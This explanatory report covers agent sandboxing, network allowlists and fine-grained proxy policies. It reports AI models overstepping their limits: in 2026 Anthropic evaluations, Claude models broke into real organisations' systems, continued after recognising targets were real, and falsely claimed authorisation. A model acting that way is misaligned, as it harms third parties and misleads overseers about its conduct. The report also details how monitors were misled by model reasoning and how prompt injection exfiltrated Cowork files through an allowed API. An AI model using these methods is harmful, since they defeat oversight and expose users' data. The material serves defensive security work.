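Declarations for agents may not provide even that limit. Agent skills are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a skill's permission field restricts nothing, so the skill can reach far more than it lists. Kapner and colleagues explain that the field, `allowed-tools`, lets Claude Code run the listed tools without asking for permission but doesn't forbid others. A reviewer would be wrong to read it as an allowlist.

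Excess access is common in recent data, though estimates depend on whether researchers count what software does or what it is permitted to do. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills and confirmed that 6,590, or 9.6%, performed actions beyond what their tasks required. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the automated jobs in which some agents run, had more privileges than they needed.

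Unneeded permissions may have caused little trouble in the past because the people who held them rarely used them. Agents may be less restrained. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* also cites a test with 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time.

A reviewer can look for unnecessary entries by removing them one at a time. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this for the permissions that a project's instruction files request. The system runs a coding task with all the requested permissions, then repeats it with one removed. If the finished code passes the same tests both times, the task didn't need that permission. For the bug-fixing agent, the reviewer could remove the npm registry and ask the agent to fix the same bug. If the agent succeeded, this fix wouldn't need the registry, but the next one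 might. A failure would be less conclusive, because agents sometimes fail for unrelated reasons.

Shi and colleagues used the method to detect malicious instruction files. It flagged all 314 malicious files in their experiment and 3 of 85 harmless ones. On average, each file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 to check. This shows that the method can expose requests unrelated to a task, such as uploading a file to a stranger's server. The experiment didn't measure how well the method removes unneeded entries from an ordinary allowlist, where most entries are useful for some tasks and not others.

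Software can also write the declaration or compare it with what a tool does. *AgentBound* (2025) generated permission lists for 48 MCP servers and compared them with lists that people had written. The generated and human-written lists agreed on 787 of 816 permissions, but only 28 of the 48 lists matched completely, so a person would still have to check each one. *ToolGuardian* (2026) compares a tool's description with its observed behaviour and flags differences such as undeclared network traffic. A separate policy determines whether to warn the user, restrict the tool or reject it. The comparison can reveal a declaration that has become too narrow, but only if the tool shows the undeclared behaviour while it is being monitored.

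## What happens when the environment does not match the declaration?

For part of 2026, some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were connected to the internet while everyone involved believed they were offline. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company, built the environments. Anthropic says it told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left machines online. Claude models then broke into the systems of real organisations.

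Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and had found three incidents by the next day. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access. The three incidents occurred in six of those runs and affected three organisations. Anthropic reached two of the organisations before publishing its account on 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

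That first search missed an incident because the AI agents used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs that had also been online. Anthropic discovered these runs in August and found a fourth incident among them, from January 2026. It disclosed the incident on 9 September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

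Nearly everything known about the models' behaviour in these runs comes from Anthropic. The company has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks.

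### How the models responded

| Model | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's personal information | Treated the machine as part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took credentials and user records from a company and, in one run, deleted a user's account | Recognised the company as real and continued |
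| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and entered a security company's database | Decided that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application and downloaded files | At first decided that it was in a simulation, but later stopped |

The fictional company in Opus 4.7's exercise had nearly the same name as a real one. When the model couldn't find the flag on the practice machine, it attacked the real company's website. It wrote that the site and its users were real, but assumed that the company was taking part because the names matched and the site was reachable from the exercise. Anthropic later replayed the transcript and interrupted the model with questions. In 75% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said that it was authorised to access the site. When asked who had authorised it, it acknowledged every time that it had no authorisation.

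Mythos 5 noted early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. According to Anthropic, it then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine authorities that issued the websites' certificates and partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The package was online for less than an hour, but 15 outside systems installed it. The model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into the security company's database.

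The environment shut down the research model's practice machine after 24 hours, partway through the run. The model tested whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that it was a sealed copy, and scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. In July, Anthropic presented the model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign that newer models respond better. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. Anthropic isn't sure whether a model like this would eventually stop anyway or could continue indefinitely.

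An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own practice machine unreachable, which left the exercise impossible to solve. It tried to end the task, but a second configuration error stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times and continued until it had used up its text budget.

Anthropic later tested how much a working way to stop would have helped. It replayed the research model's run, this time telling the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up within four turns of the practice machine's disappearance every time. A reliable way to stop is therefore a simple safeguard when an environment breaks.

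### Why a false statement of isolation can be worse than none

If a prompt doesn't mention the network, an agent that reaches an unfamiliar website has to consider that the site may be real. If the prompt rules out internet access, the agent can infer that anything it reaches is part of the exercise, so reaching a system seems to prove that attacking it is allowed. This may help explain even the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was real but treated its ability to reach the site as a sign of permission.

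The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* sums up the cause as an accidental lie that the model believed. Anthropic's first account similarly described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. But in September Anthropic withdrew that judgement, saying that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

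Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 support the revision. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Adding more realistic details to the transcript made the model more likely to acknowledge that the internet might be real, but hardly changed what it did. A plain statement was the only change that worked. With one line of output stating that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

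The false prompt therefore doesn't excuse the models, but they used it as a convenient premise in their reasoning. How much it contributed is uncertain, and Anthropic says only that a truthful prompt might have changed their behaviour. Anthropic also suspects that training plays a part. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure may lean towards concluding that it is in one.

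The statement also affected people's decisions. Anthropic ran the models without the classifiers that normally block hacking so that it could measure what they could do. It says this is safe only if the environment is properly contained, and it was relying on containment that wasn't there. If it had known that the machines were online, it would have had reason to keep the classifiers on or to watch the runs closely.

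Anthropic now asks evaluators to phrase network limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet." That instruction still makes sense if the model's machine turns out to be online, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false. But the effect of an instruction can fade during a long run. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within its assigned systems, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

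### What would have caught the problem

Anthropic names several checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The companies could have validated every path to the internet before the evaluations and monitored the logs during them. They could also have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly afterwards.

The first check has to cover every path to the internet, including those through other machines the agent can reach. Opus 4.7's own container had direct internet access, while the research model and the early Opus 4.6 got out through other machines in the exercise, which were online. A tester who tried only a direct connection from the agent's machine could have found the first opening and missed the second.

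Live monitoring would have had plenty of time to work. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of activity, according to Anthropic. An alert on network traffic would also have been simple to write, because any successful connection from a supposedly offline environment to a public address shows that something is wrong, whatever the agent's reason for connecting.

Monitors that judge an agent's behaviour are less predictable. One that Anthropic tested, which reads transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the claim in the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, the rate rose to about 50%. But the same monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing, so removing the reasoning would have hidden that incident. Claude Code's automated reviewer would have blocked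 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because that run looked like an ordinary exercise.

### What Anthropic changed in August

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its own systems and monitoring its internal agents, but this work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

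Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. During the pause, it built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. If the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents.

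Partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to commit to a set of rules. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model's API, and the API key has to stay outside. In the notation of the ten-line policy, that leaves a single entry:

```yaml
default: deny
allow:
  - host: api.anthropic.com
    port: 443
    credential: model-key
```

To address gaps between the declaration and the running system, the rules also require the partner to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Before starting, the partner should also have the model under test try to escape, without internet access and under close supervision. Each prompt has to state which targets and actions are permitted, and a monitor given those limits has to watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic.

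Partners should also confirm that each exercise is solvable, because in three of the four incidents the model turned to outside systems after it failed to reach or defeat its assigned target.

Anthropic also searched its own recent evaluations for similar faults and found several misconfigurations that models had used, so Irregular's environments were not the only ones that differed from what their operators intended. None of these misconfigurations led to a compromise outside the sandbox, and Anthropic found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox to reach outside systems.

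Newer models don't remove the need for these measures. In a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic. These rates may overstate the danger, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and because models that concluded they were in a simulation were right.

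### When the internet access is intentional

On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's evaluations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off its cybersecurity safeguards. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the model didn't escape its sandbox, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

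In this case the network was as open as the researchers intended. Validating the internet paths would have found nothing wrong, because the problem was what the model did with access it was supposed to have. Closing the network would have prevented those actions, but the test could not have run as designed. Anthropic's rules for partners have a separate requirement for evaluations that need the internet. Anthropic and the partner must first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

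The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that by October Anthropic had stopped relying on such judgements for its own tests. On 9 October the company announced that it was restricting live internet access in all its internal evaluations, not only those about cybersecurity, until it could show that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. It discontinued some public evaluations or moved them offline.

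The decision followed a wider review that found models had misused websites during ordinary tasks. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases, some involving government agencies. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5, working through example tasks on randomly chosen pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but they didn't mention submitting forms.

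Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the four break-ins. But detection could be slow even when everyone knew the model was online. Haiku 4.5 sent the police tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The police had flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

One October case also involved a mismatch between the intended and actual environments. An unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. If the live website had been unreachable, losing the practice copy would only have ended the exercise.

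According to The Tribune, Anthropic tested its new detection and blocking tools on the reported cases, and the tools blocked all of them. This is a reasonable minimum, but the tools might not do as well on behaviour nobody has seen yet. Keeping the evaluations offline in the meantime avoids relying on the tools.

### Jobs that continue without their sandbox

A mismatch can also arise without any misunderstanding between people, if software is designed to continue when its protection is missing. For example, GitLab by default runs a job without a sandbox if it can't create one. GitLab uses Anthropic's standalone sandbox program, and says this happens if the project's container image doesn't include the program or if the job lacks the privileges to start it. GitLab puts a warning in the job's log.

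Everything the policy declares then stops applying. The project's domain list has no effect, and neither does the organisation's baseline, even in strict mode. The agent can reach any destination the build machine can. A reviewer who reads both policies would find them unchanged. The only sign of the problem would be a line in a log that people usually open when a job has failed, and this job appears to have succeeded.

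The fix is to fail closed, which GitLab now supports with a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". When it is on, a job that would have run without the sandbox stops with an error instead. An administrator can turn it on for a whole GitLab installation, and the owner of a top-level group can do so for every project in the group. Individual projects can't turn it off. The setting still can't guarantee isolation in projects that customise their image or setup script. For jobs that may run without the sandbox, GitLab recommends a firewall on the build machine, which limits outgoing traffic whether or not the sandbox starts.

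GitLab's default is meant to keep agents working when the sandbox can't start. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes a June incident in which a change to the default configuration made agents fail to start when the sandbox was on. The agents needed a kind of long-lived connection to GitLab that the sandbox's proxy didn't support, and the new configuration didn't route those connections around the proxy. GitLab reversed the change and suggested a workaround until the fix reached everyone.

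For an agent that handles private code or credentials, failing closed is usually worth the interruption. People notice an outage and repair it, as GitLab did, but an agent without a sandbox can run for months before anyone reads the warning. The same reasoning led Saltzer and Schroeder to prefer lists of permitted destinations. An administrator who has been through such an outage may still prefer jobs that continue. Continuing with a warning may be acceptable if the agent has no access to private code or credentials and runs on a machine with no route to anything sensitive.

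### Setup steps that run before the sandbox

Even when the sandbox starts correctly, the domain list doesn't apply while a project's setup script installs the bug-fixing agent's JavaScript packages, because GitLab runs that script outside the sandbox.

The script itself may be harmless, but any code that a package runs during installation can access both the internet and the user's tokens. It can also change files that the agent may use later.

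GitLab recommends approval rules that control who can write the setup commands, but an approved command can still download a compromised package. A technical limit has to be in place before the first command runs. A firewall on the build machine would be, because it covers the whole job.

Vercel's sandbox product takes this approach with a firewall on the host, outside the virtual machine. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, recommends removing access to the package registry after setup, as Cloudflare's example does. Setup then has more access than the agent but is still limited to a list.

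### Faults in the enforcement itself

A sandbox that is running from the start may still apply the wrong rule. Tuttle lists several ways this can happen, including an empty allowlist that fails open. A person who leaves the list empty probably means that the agent may contact nothing, but a program may treat the empty list as a sign that nobody has set any restrictions, and allow everything.

To fix this fault, the program should treat an empty list as blocking every destination, and should not start if it can't read the policy. The fault is easy to miss because most testers use a list with a few entries, which works correctly, so a test suite should include the empty list as its own case.

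Another fault on Tuttle's list occurs when the program that checks a hostname interprets it differently from the proxy that makes the connection, so the program approves one destination and the proxy connects to another. This mismatch cannot occur if a single program interprets the name once and both the decision and the connection use that result.

GitLab's code change *Allow /tmp writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* reports a different kind of fault, which GitLab found in its own product. The sandbox's settings file was in a folder the agent could write to, so the agent could overwrite the rules that confined it. Changing the file wouldn't have affected a sandbox that was already running, which limited the danger. The change moved the file to a separate folder and explicitly denied the agent permission to write there. GitLab could then open the rest of the machine's temporary folder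 to agents, which had already been trying to use it.

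## What can an agent do through an allowed destination, and can finer rules limit it?

In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor got Anthropic's Claude Cowork to send a user's files to an outsider while contacting only hosts on its allowlist. The files went through Anthropic's own API, which was on the list because Cowork can't work without it (Willison, 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*).

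According to Anthropic, a file in the folder that the user had shared with Cowork contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's API with the attacker's key. The egress proxy let the upload through because the API was an allowed destination. The key determines which account receives an upload, so the files ended up in the attacker's account.

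Every control worked as declared. The proxy enforced its list, and the user's own credentials stayed outside the virtual machine, where the attacker couldn't steal them. But the agent could still send files to any Anthropic customer through the one host on the list.

Using a more capable model didn't prevent the theft. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that PromptArmor first demonstrated it with Claude Haiku, Anthropic's weakest model, and that Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable, also uploaded the files.

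The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the weakness in Claude's tool for running code to Anthropic on 25 October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*. Anthropic closed the report, saying this was a model safety issue and not a security vulnerability. After Rehberger published his findings, Anthropic said that such reports were in scope. Treating the weakness as a model safety issue left it to the model to refuse the upload, but Anthropic eventually fixed the problem in Cowork's proxy.

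### From destination filter to capability grant

Anthropic says it had thought of the allowlist as a filter on the destinations Claude may talk to. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant" that gives the agent every function it can reach through that domain. The entry for `api.anthropic.com` let Claude consult the model, but it also let Claude upload files to anyone's account. simedw similarly says that a firewall rule allowing this host allows every model, operation and credential.

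Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that intercepts traffic to its API. The proxy passes only requests with the session token that Anthropic issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from another address. Cowork can still send files to Anthropic, but only with its own token.

The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. The virtual machine's own token can be identified only from inside it. But as with any control inside the virtual machine, an agent with root access might be able to tamper with the proxy.

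Credential injection doesn't automatically provide the same protection. If a request carries an attacker's key instead of a placeholder, a proxy that only replaces placeholders may forward the request unchanged. An example handler from Cloudflare avoids this by overwriting any `Authorization` header the program supplied. A proxy that refuses every credential except its own would also work, as long as it checks everywhere the service accepts one.

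### What the three destinations let a sender do

PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) offers questions for judging a domain before adding it. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but anyone can check its examples against what the services do. Together with Anthropic's repair, they point to three properties that make a domain risky:

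- Many customers share it. An entry such as `*.amazonaws.com` covers the developer's storage and the attacker's.
- It accepts text or files. Anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm, and Google Docs also hosts forms that can collect data for whoever created them.
- It fetches other addresses on request. The service can then contact a site for the agent that the proxy would have refused.

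The three destinations of the bug-fixing agent compare as follows:

| | GitHub | npm registry | Anthropic's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a stranger have an account? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What can a sender leave there? | Code and comments, often in public | Packages, often in public | Prompts and files, in the account that owns the key |
| Can it contact other addresses? | Yes, for example to report events in a project | Not as part of installing a package | Yes, for some requests |
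| What does the agent need? | Access to one project | Downloads | Model requests under the operator's key |

The agent needs only a small part of what each host offers. The ten-line policy limits the registry to GET requests but leaves GitHub and the model API fully open. In October 2025, Anthropic warned in its Claude Code documentation that allowing broad domains such as `github.com` may allow exfiltration. Preset lists also allow broad domains. OpenAI's 71-domain preset includes `github.com`, `npmjs.org`, `google.com` and `azure.com`.

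Data can also flow the other way. PromptArmor notes that an attacker can use GitHub to give a deceived agent further instructions.

### Narrowing the GitHub entry

In the ten-line policy, the GitHub entry specifies the host, the port and the credential. A policy author can add five kinds of rule to this entry, each more precise than the last. All five require either a proxy that terminates TLS or a program outside the sandbox that performs the action.

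**Methods.** OpenAI lets users restrict Codex to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the web methods that normally change nothing. NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy* does the same for GitHub's API with a single line, `access: read-only`. Such a rule is cheap, and it suits the npm registry because publishing a package requires another method. It does little for the GitHub entry, since Git uses POST for both downloads and uploads:

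```yaml
  - host: github.com
    port: 443
    credential: project-token
    methods: [GET, POST]
```

The agent can no longer use methods such as DELETE, but it can still upload code to any project for which it has a working token. Even a rule that allows only GET doesn't stop every leak, because a web address can contain data. PromptArmor points out that some online forms accept answers through the address.

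**Paths.** A path rule limits the part of the address after the host name. On GitHub, that part contains the project's owner and name, so one more line excludes an attacker's project:

```yaml
  - host: github.com
    port: 443
    credential: project-token
    methods: [GET, POST]
    paths: ["/example-org/shop.git/**"]
```

Git also uses different addresses for downloads and uploads, so a path rule can separate them where a method rule couldn't.

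Whoever writes the rule has to know exactly which addresses a tool requests. GitHub accepts a project's address with or without the `.git` ending, so the rule above would block an agent that uses the shorter form. A looser rule, `/example-org/shop*`, would also match a project called `shop-public`. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* has users look at a request's method and path to work out which rule to add or adjust.

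Some services use one address for everything. GitHub's GraphQL interface receives requests to read and to change data at the same path, both as POST, so path and method rules can't be used to allow one and block the other. NVIDIA's format can also allow a host without inspecting its traffic, and path rules apply only after the policy author declares a protocol.

**Accounts.** An account rule refuses credentials that the operator didn't supply:

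```yaml
  - host: github.com
    port: 443
    credential: project-token
    other_credentials: refuse
    methods: [GET, POST]
    paths: ["/example-org/shop.git/**"]
```

This adds little here because the path already names the project, and an attacker's token normally can't change which project that is. For Anthropic's API, the rule is decisive because every customer uploads files to the same path and only the key separates their accounts. To enforce the rule, the operator has to find every place in a request where the service accepts a credential. The agent can still do anything that the operator's own credential permits.

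**Content.** A proxy can also read the body of a request. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the sandbox holds only a limited credential, and a proxy exchanges it for the user's real GitHub token. According to Anthropic, the proxy first checks that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch. The bug-fixing agent's entry could include the same limit:

```yaml
  - host: github.com
    port: 443
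    credential: project-token
    other_credentials: refuse
    methods: [GET, POST]
    paths: ["/example-org/shop.git/**"]
    push_branches: [fix-login-bug]
```

A rule that limits Git pushes to a permitted branch stops a deceived agent from overwriting the project's main branch, even if the token would allow it. This rule takes more work to enforce than the others because someone has to write a program that understands Git's upload format, and another for each service with its own format. The agent can still put sabotaged code or a stolen file in the permitted branch.

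**Typed operations.** The most precise option is to take away the agent's write access and let it request named operations. GitHub Agentic Workflows does this with "safe outputs". According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the agent runs with read-only access and describes the action it wants in a structured format. A separate job with the necessary permission then performs it. For the bug-fixing agent, the operation would be a pull request, which proposes a change for the project's maintainers to review:

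```yaml
  - host: github.com
    port: 443
    credential: read-only-token
    other_credentials: refuse
    methods: [GET, POST]
    paths: ["/example-org/shop.git/**"]
operations:
  - create-pull-request:
      max: 1
```

The agent can't delete a branch or change the project's settings because no operation exists for either. The format can also limit how often the agent acts. In a December 2025 version of the feature, a workflow could create at most one issue by default, according to GitHub Next's *Safe Outputs*.

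Somebody has to build each operation, and it may behave differently from the action it replaces. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* explains that pull requests created through such an operation don't start a project's automated checks by default. If an organisation's settings prevent the job from creating pull requests, the job opens an issue with a link to the branch instead.

The pull request still carries text and code that the agent wrote. If the project is public, anyone can read them, so the agent could leak a stolen file through a valid pull request. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with network access can leak data the agent can read.

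### A ceiling set by the data's owner

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies rules to a service's replies as well as to the agent's requests, because an agent can't leak data it never received. The researchers work at Redpanda Data, a software company that uses a fuller version of the system in production.

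Their proxy translates each tool call into an operation on particular records and fields. Two policies then apply. The owner of the data sets the most that any agent may do, and a separate policy for each agent can only narrow it:

exchanges allowed by both policies ⊆ exchanges allowed by the owner's policy

Suppose the bug-fixing agent asks for a list of bug reports. The owner's policy permits the query q, returns up to n reports and includes the fields in the set F. The agent's policy adds the condition t, that the reports belong to one project, sets a limit of 100 and names its own set of fields, G. The proxy combines them like this:

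- query: q ∧ t
- number of reports: min(n, 100)
- fields: F ∩ G

The agent's policy can't add a field that the owner left out, whereas a project in GitLab's flexible mode can add to the organisation's list. The proxy can also hold a call until someone outside the agent decides on it. If the policies disagree, the stricter result applies.

Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version with 71 tasks on imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track bugs and support requests. Four models performed each task three times, with six data-handling rules in the prompt. The study comprised 3,621 trials across all its configurations. The main comparison was between agents with only the prompt rules and agents that also had the proxy:

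| | Prompt rules only | Prompt rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| A forbidden change took effect | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| The agent completed the requested task | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| The agent completed it safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

Many tasks were variants of the same scenario. When the researchers gave each scenario equal weight, the proxy reduced security failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). Safe completion rose by 21.8 points. Another model attacked both setups in 20 of the tasks and changed its approach after each reply. It caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed runs without the proxy and 2 of 227 with it.

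In the same study, agents without any rules repeated an exact protected value in 27.5% of their final answers. Prompt rules alone reduced this to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the model almost as often as before, so the agents were mostly withholding data they had already received. A second model that reviewed the agent's answers had the same limitation, because it acted only after the data had arrived or the change had happened.

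Some information got past the proxy. In four trials, an agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another, it filtered records by a hidden field and learned about the field's contents from the number of matches. The researchers suggest minimum group sizes and limits on repeated queries to address the second problem, but didn't test either defence.

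### Checking where a value came from

The bug-fixing agent may legitimately push code to GitHub, but an attacker could write a bug report that tells it to push to the wrong project. A rule that checks only the operation would allow that push. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) adds a check on where each important value in a request came from.

Their system, AgentCap, issues a signed permission for each tool call. A permission for the bug-fixing agent could look like this in a notation close to theirs:

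```text
grant push_code {
  action: write
  resource: "git/projects"
  intent: [fix_bug]
  requires: [run_tests]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [project]
}
```

Before pushing, the agent must already hold permission to run the tests. The new permission lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The last line makes AgentCap check where the project's name came from. AgentCap accepts the name if it appears in the user's request, but refuses if it appears only in untrusted content, such as the bug report. The model fills in the intent field itself, so AgentCap uses that field only to tie the permission to an approved purpose, not as evidence of good faith.

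AgentCap also reduces an agent's access after suspicious behaviour. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every refused call multiplies the score by 0.7. AgentCap removes write access after two refusals in a row and blocks the agent entirely after three.

Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of tasks with prompt injections hidden in the data. Together they contain 2,003 attacks. In the table, the arrows show the change from an unprotected agent to one with AgentCap:

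| | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | Down 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | Down 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | Down 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | Down 5.9 points |

The researchers ran each setting once, so small differences may be chance. Some of the remaining attacks required only that the agent write a particular reply, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others succeeded because the policy didn't protect the relevant value or hadn't marked its source as untrusted.

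The origin check suits tasks in which the user names the important values. A user who asks an agent to pay the invoice in a file hasn't named the recipient, so AgentCap would block the payment unless the policy's author had marked that part of the file as trusted. But then anyone who forged the invoice could choose the recipient.

### Grants tied to a purpose

AgentCap asks where a value came from. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, ask what the data is for. In their system, a grant names its holder, a purpose, the kinds of data the holder may move, the permitted operations and the permitted destinations. DelegateGuard allows an action only if all of these conditions hold:

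- the agent is the grant's holder
- its purpose falls within the grant's purpose
- the operation and destination are on the grant's lists
- every label on the data is in the grant
- nobody has revoked the grant or any grant from which it derives

An agent can narrow a grant when passing it to a sub-agent but can't widen it, much as with Dantuluri and Sundi's tokens. The systems that supply the data, such as an email connector, assign the labels; the model doesn't.

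Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five office workflows with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In 45 runs with an attack, data leaked 38 times without DelegateGuard and 9 times with it. The agents also completed all 45 of the runs that had no attack.

An ordinary allowlist did as well as DelegateGuard in some tests. In 26 attacks that mostly stayed within the agent's permissions, data leaked three times with each, compared with 18 times for an unrestricted agent. In ten further cases, the allowlist allowed all ten and DelegateGuard blocked them all. In five of these, the agent tried to act after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination.

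All nine leaks in the 45 runs came from the same workflow, in which an agent reviewed code and posted comments on a public project. The researchers prove that a rule that doesn't check what comments contain could not have prevented these leaks without also blocking harmless comments. Everything else the rule checks is identical for a comment with a secret in it, so a rule that allows the harmless comment also allows the secret to be posted where an attacker can read it.

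The bug-fixing agent is in this position whenever its project is public. A rule for project, branch and operation limits where the agent may publish, but something else has to check what it publishes. An automatic filter could do this. The filter in this study stopped every leak in the 26 attacks, but it also blocked four of five legitimate actions because they contained labelled data that the agent was supposed to send. A person can review the code in a pull request, but on a public project any secret in it is already visible by then.

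### Are fine rules too hard to write?

One objection to rules this detailed is that few teams will write them, and another is that they will block useful work. There is good evidence for the first. OpenAI warns that even for a plain list of domains, finding the right entries may take "some trial and error". Rules about the fields in a reply also need a description of that reply, which tools rarely provide. Millstone and colleagues cite a count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers, of which only 234 included a description of their output format, and wrote the descriptions for Jira and ServiceNow by hand.

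Experts make mistakes in such policies too. Suresh and Gao wrote a program that checks a policy for contradictions. It found that two conflicting rules in their customer service policy, which had only eight permissions, prevented any agent from deleting a customer. Their banking policy had a similar fault.

Letting a model write the rules saves labour, but it can reduce the number of tasks agents complete. On AgentDojo, Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap's hand-written policies with Progent, which has the model generate a policy for each task. With GPT-4o and no attack, agents completed 78.4% of tasks under AgentCap and 68.0% under Progent. The generated rules often permitted only the values the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. However, Suresh and Gao had the task descriptions when they wrote their policies, and a company can't foresee its agents' tasks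 as well.

The evidence that fine rules break useful work is weaker than the headline figures suggest. In the study by Millstone and colleagues, task completion fell 18 points, from 79.1% to 60.9%. But the policy was supposed to refuse or hold 12 of the 71 tasks (17%), and agents with the proxy completed none of those, which could account for most of the fall. When the policy was meant to let a task through unchanged, agents completed it 90% of the time, but there were only five such tasks, too few to show how often the proxy would obstruct ordinary work.

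Millstone and colleagues also added their rules in stages, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which shows what the extra precision achieved:

| Rules | No security failure | Task completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on calls and records | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
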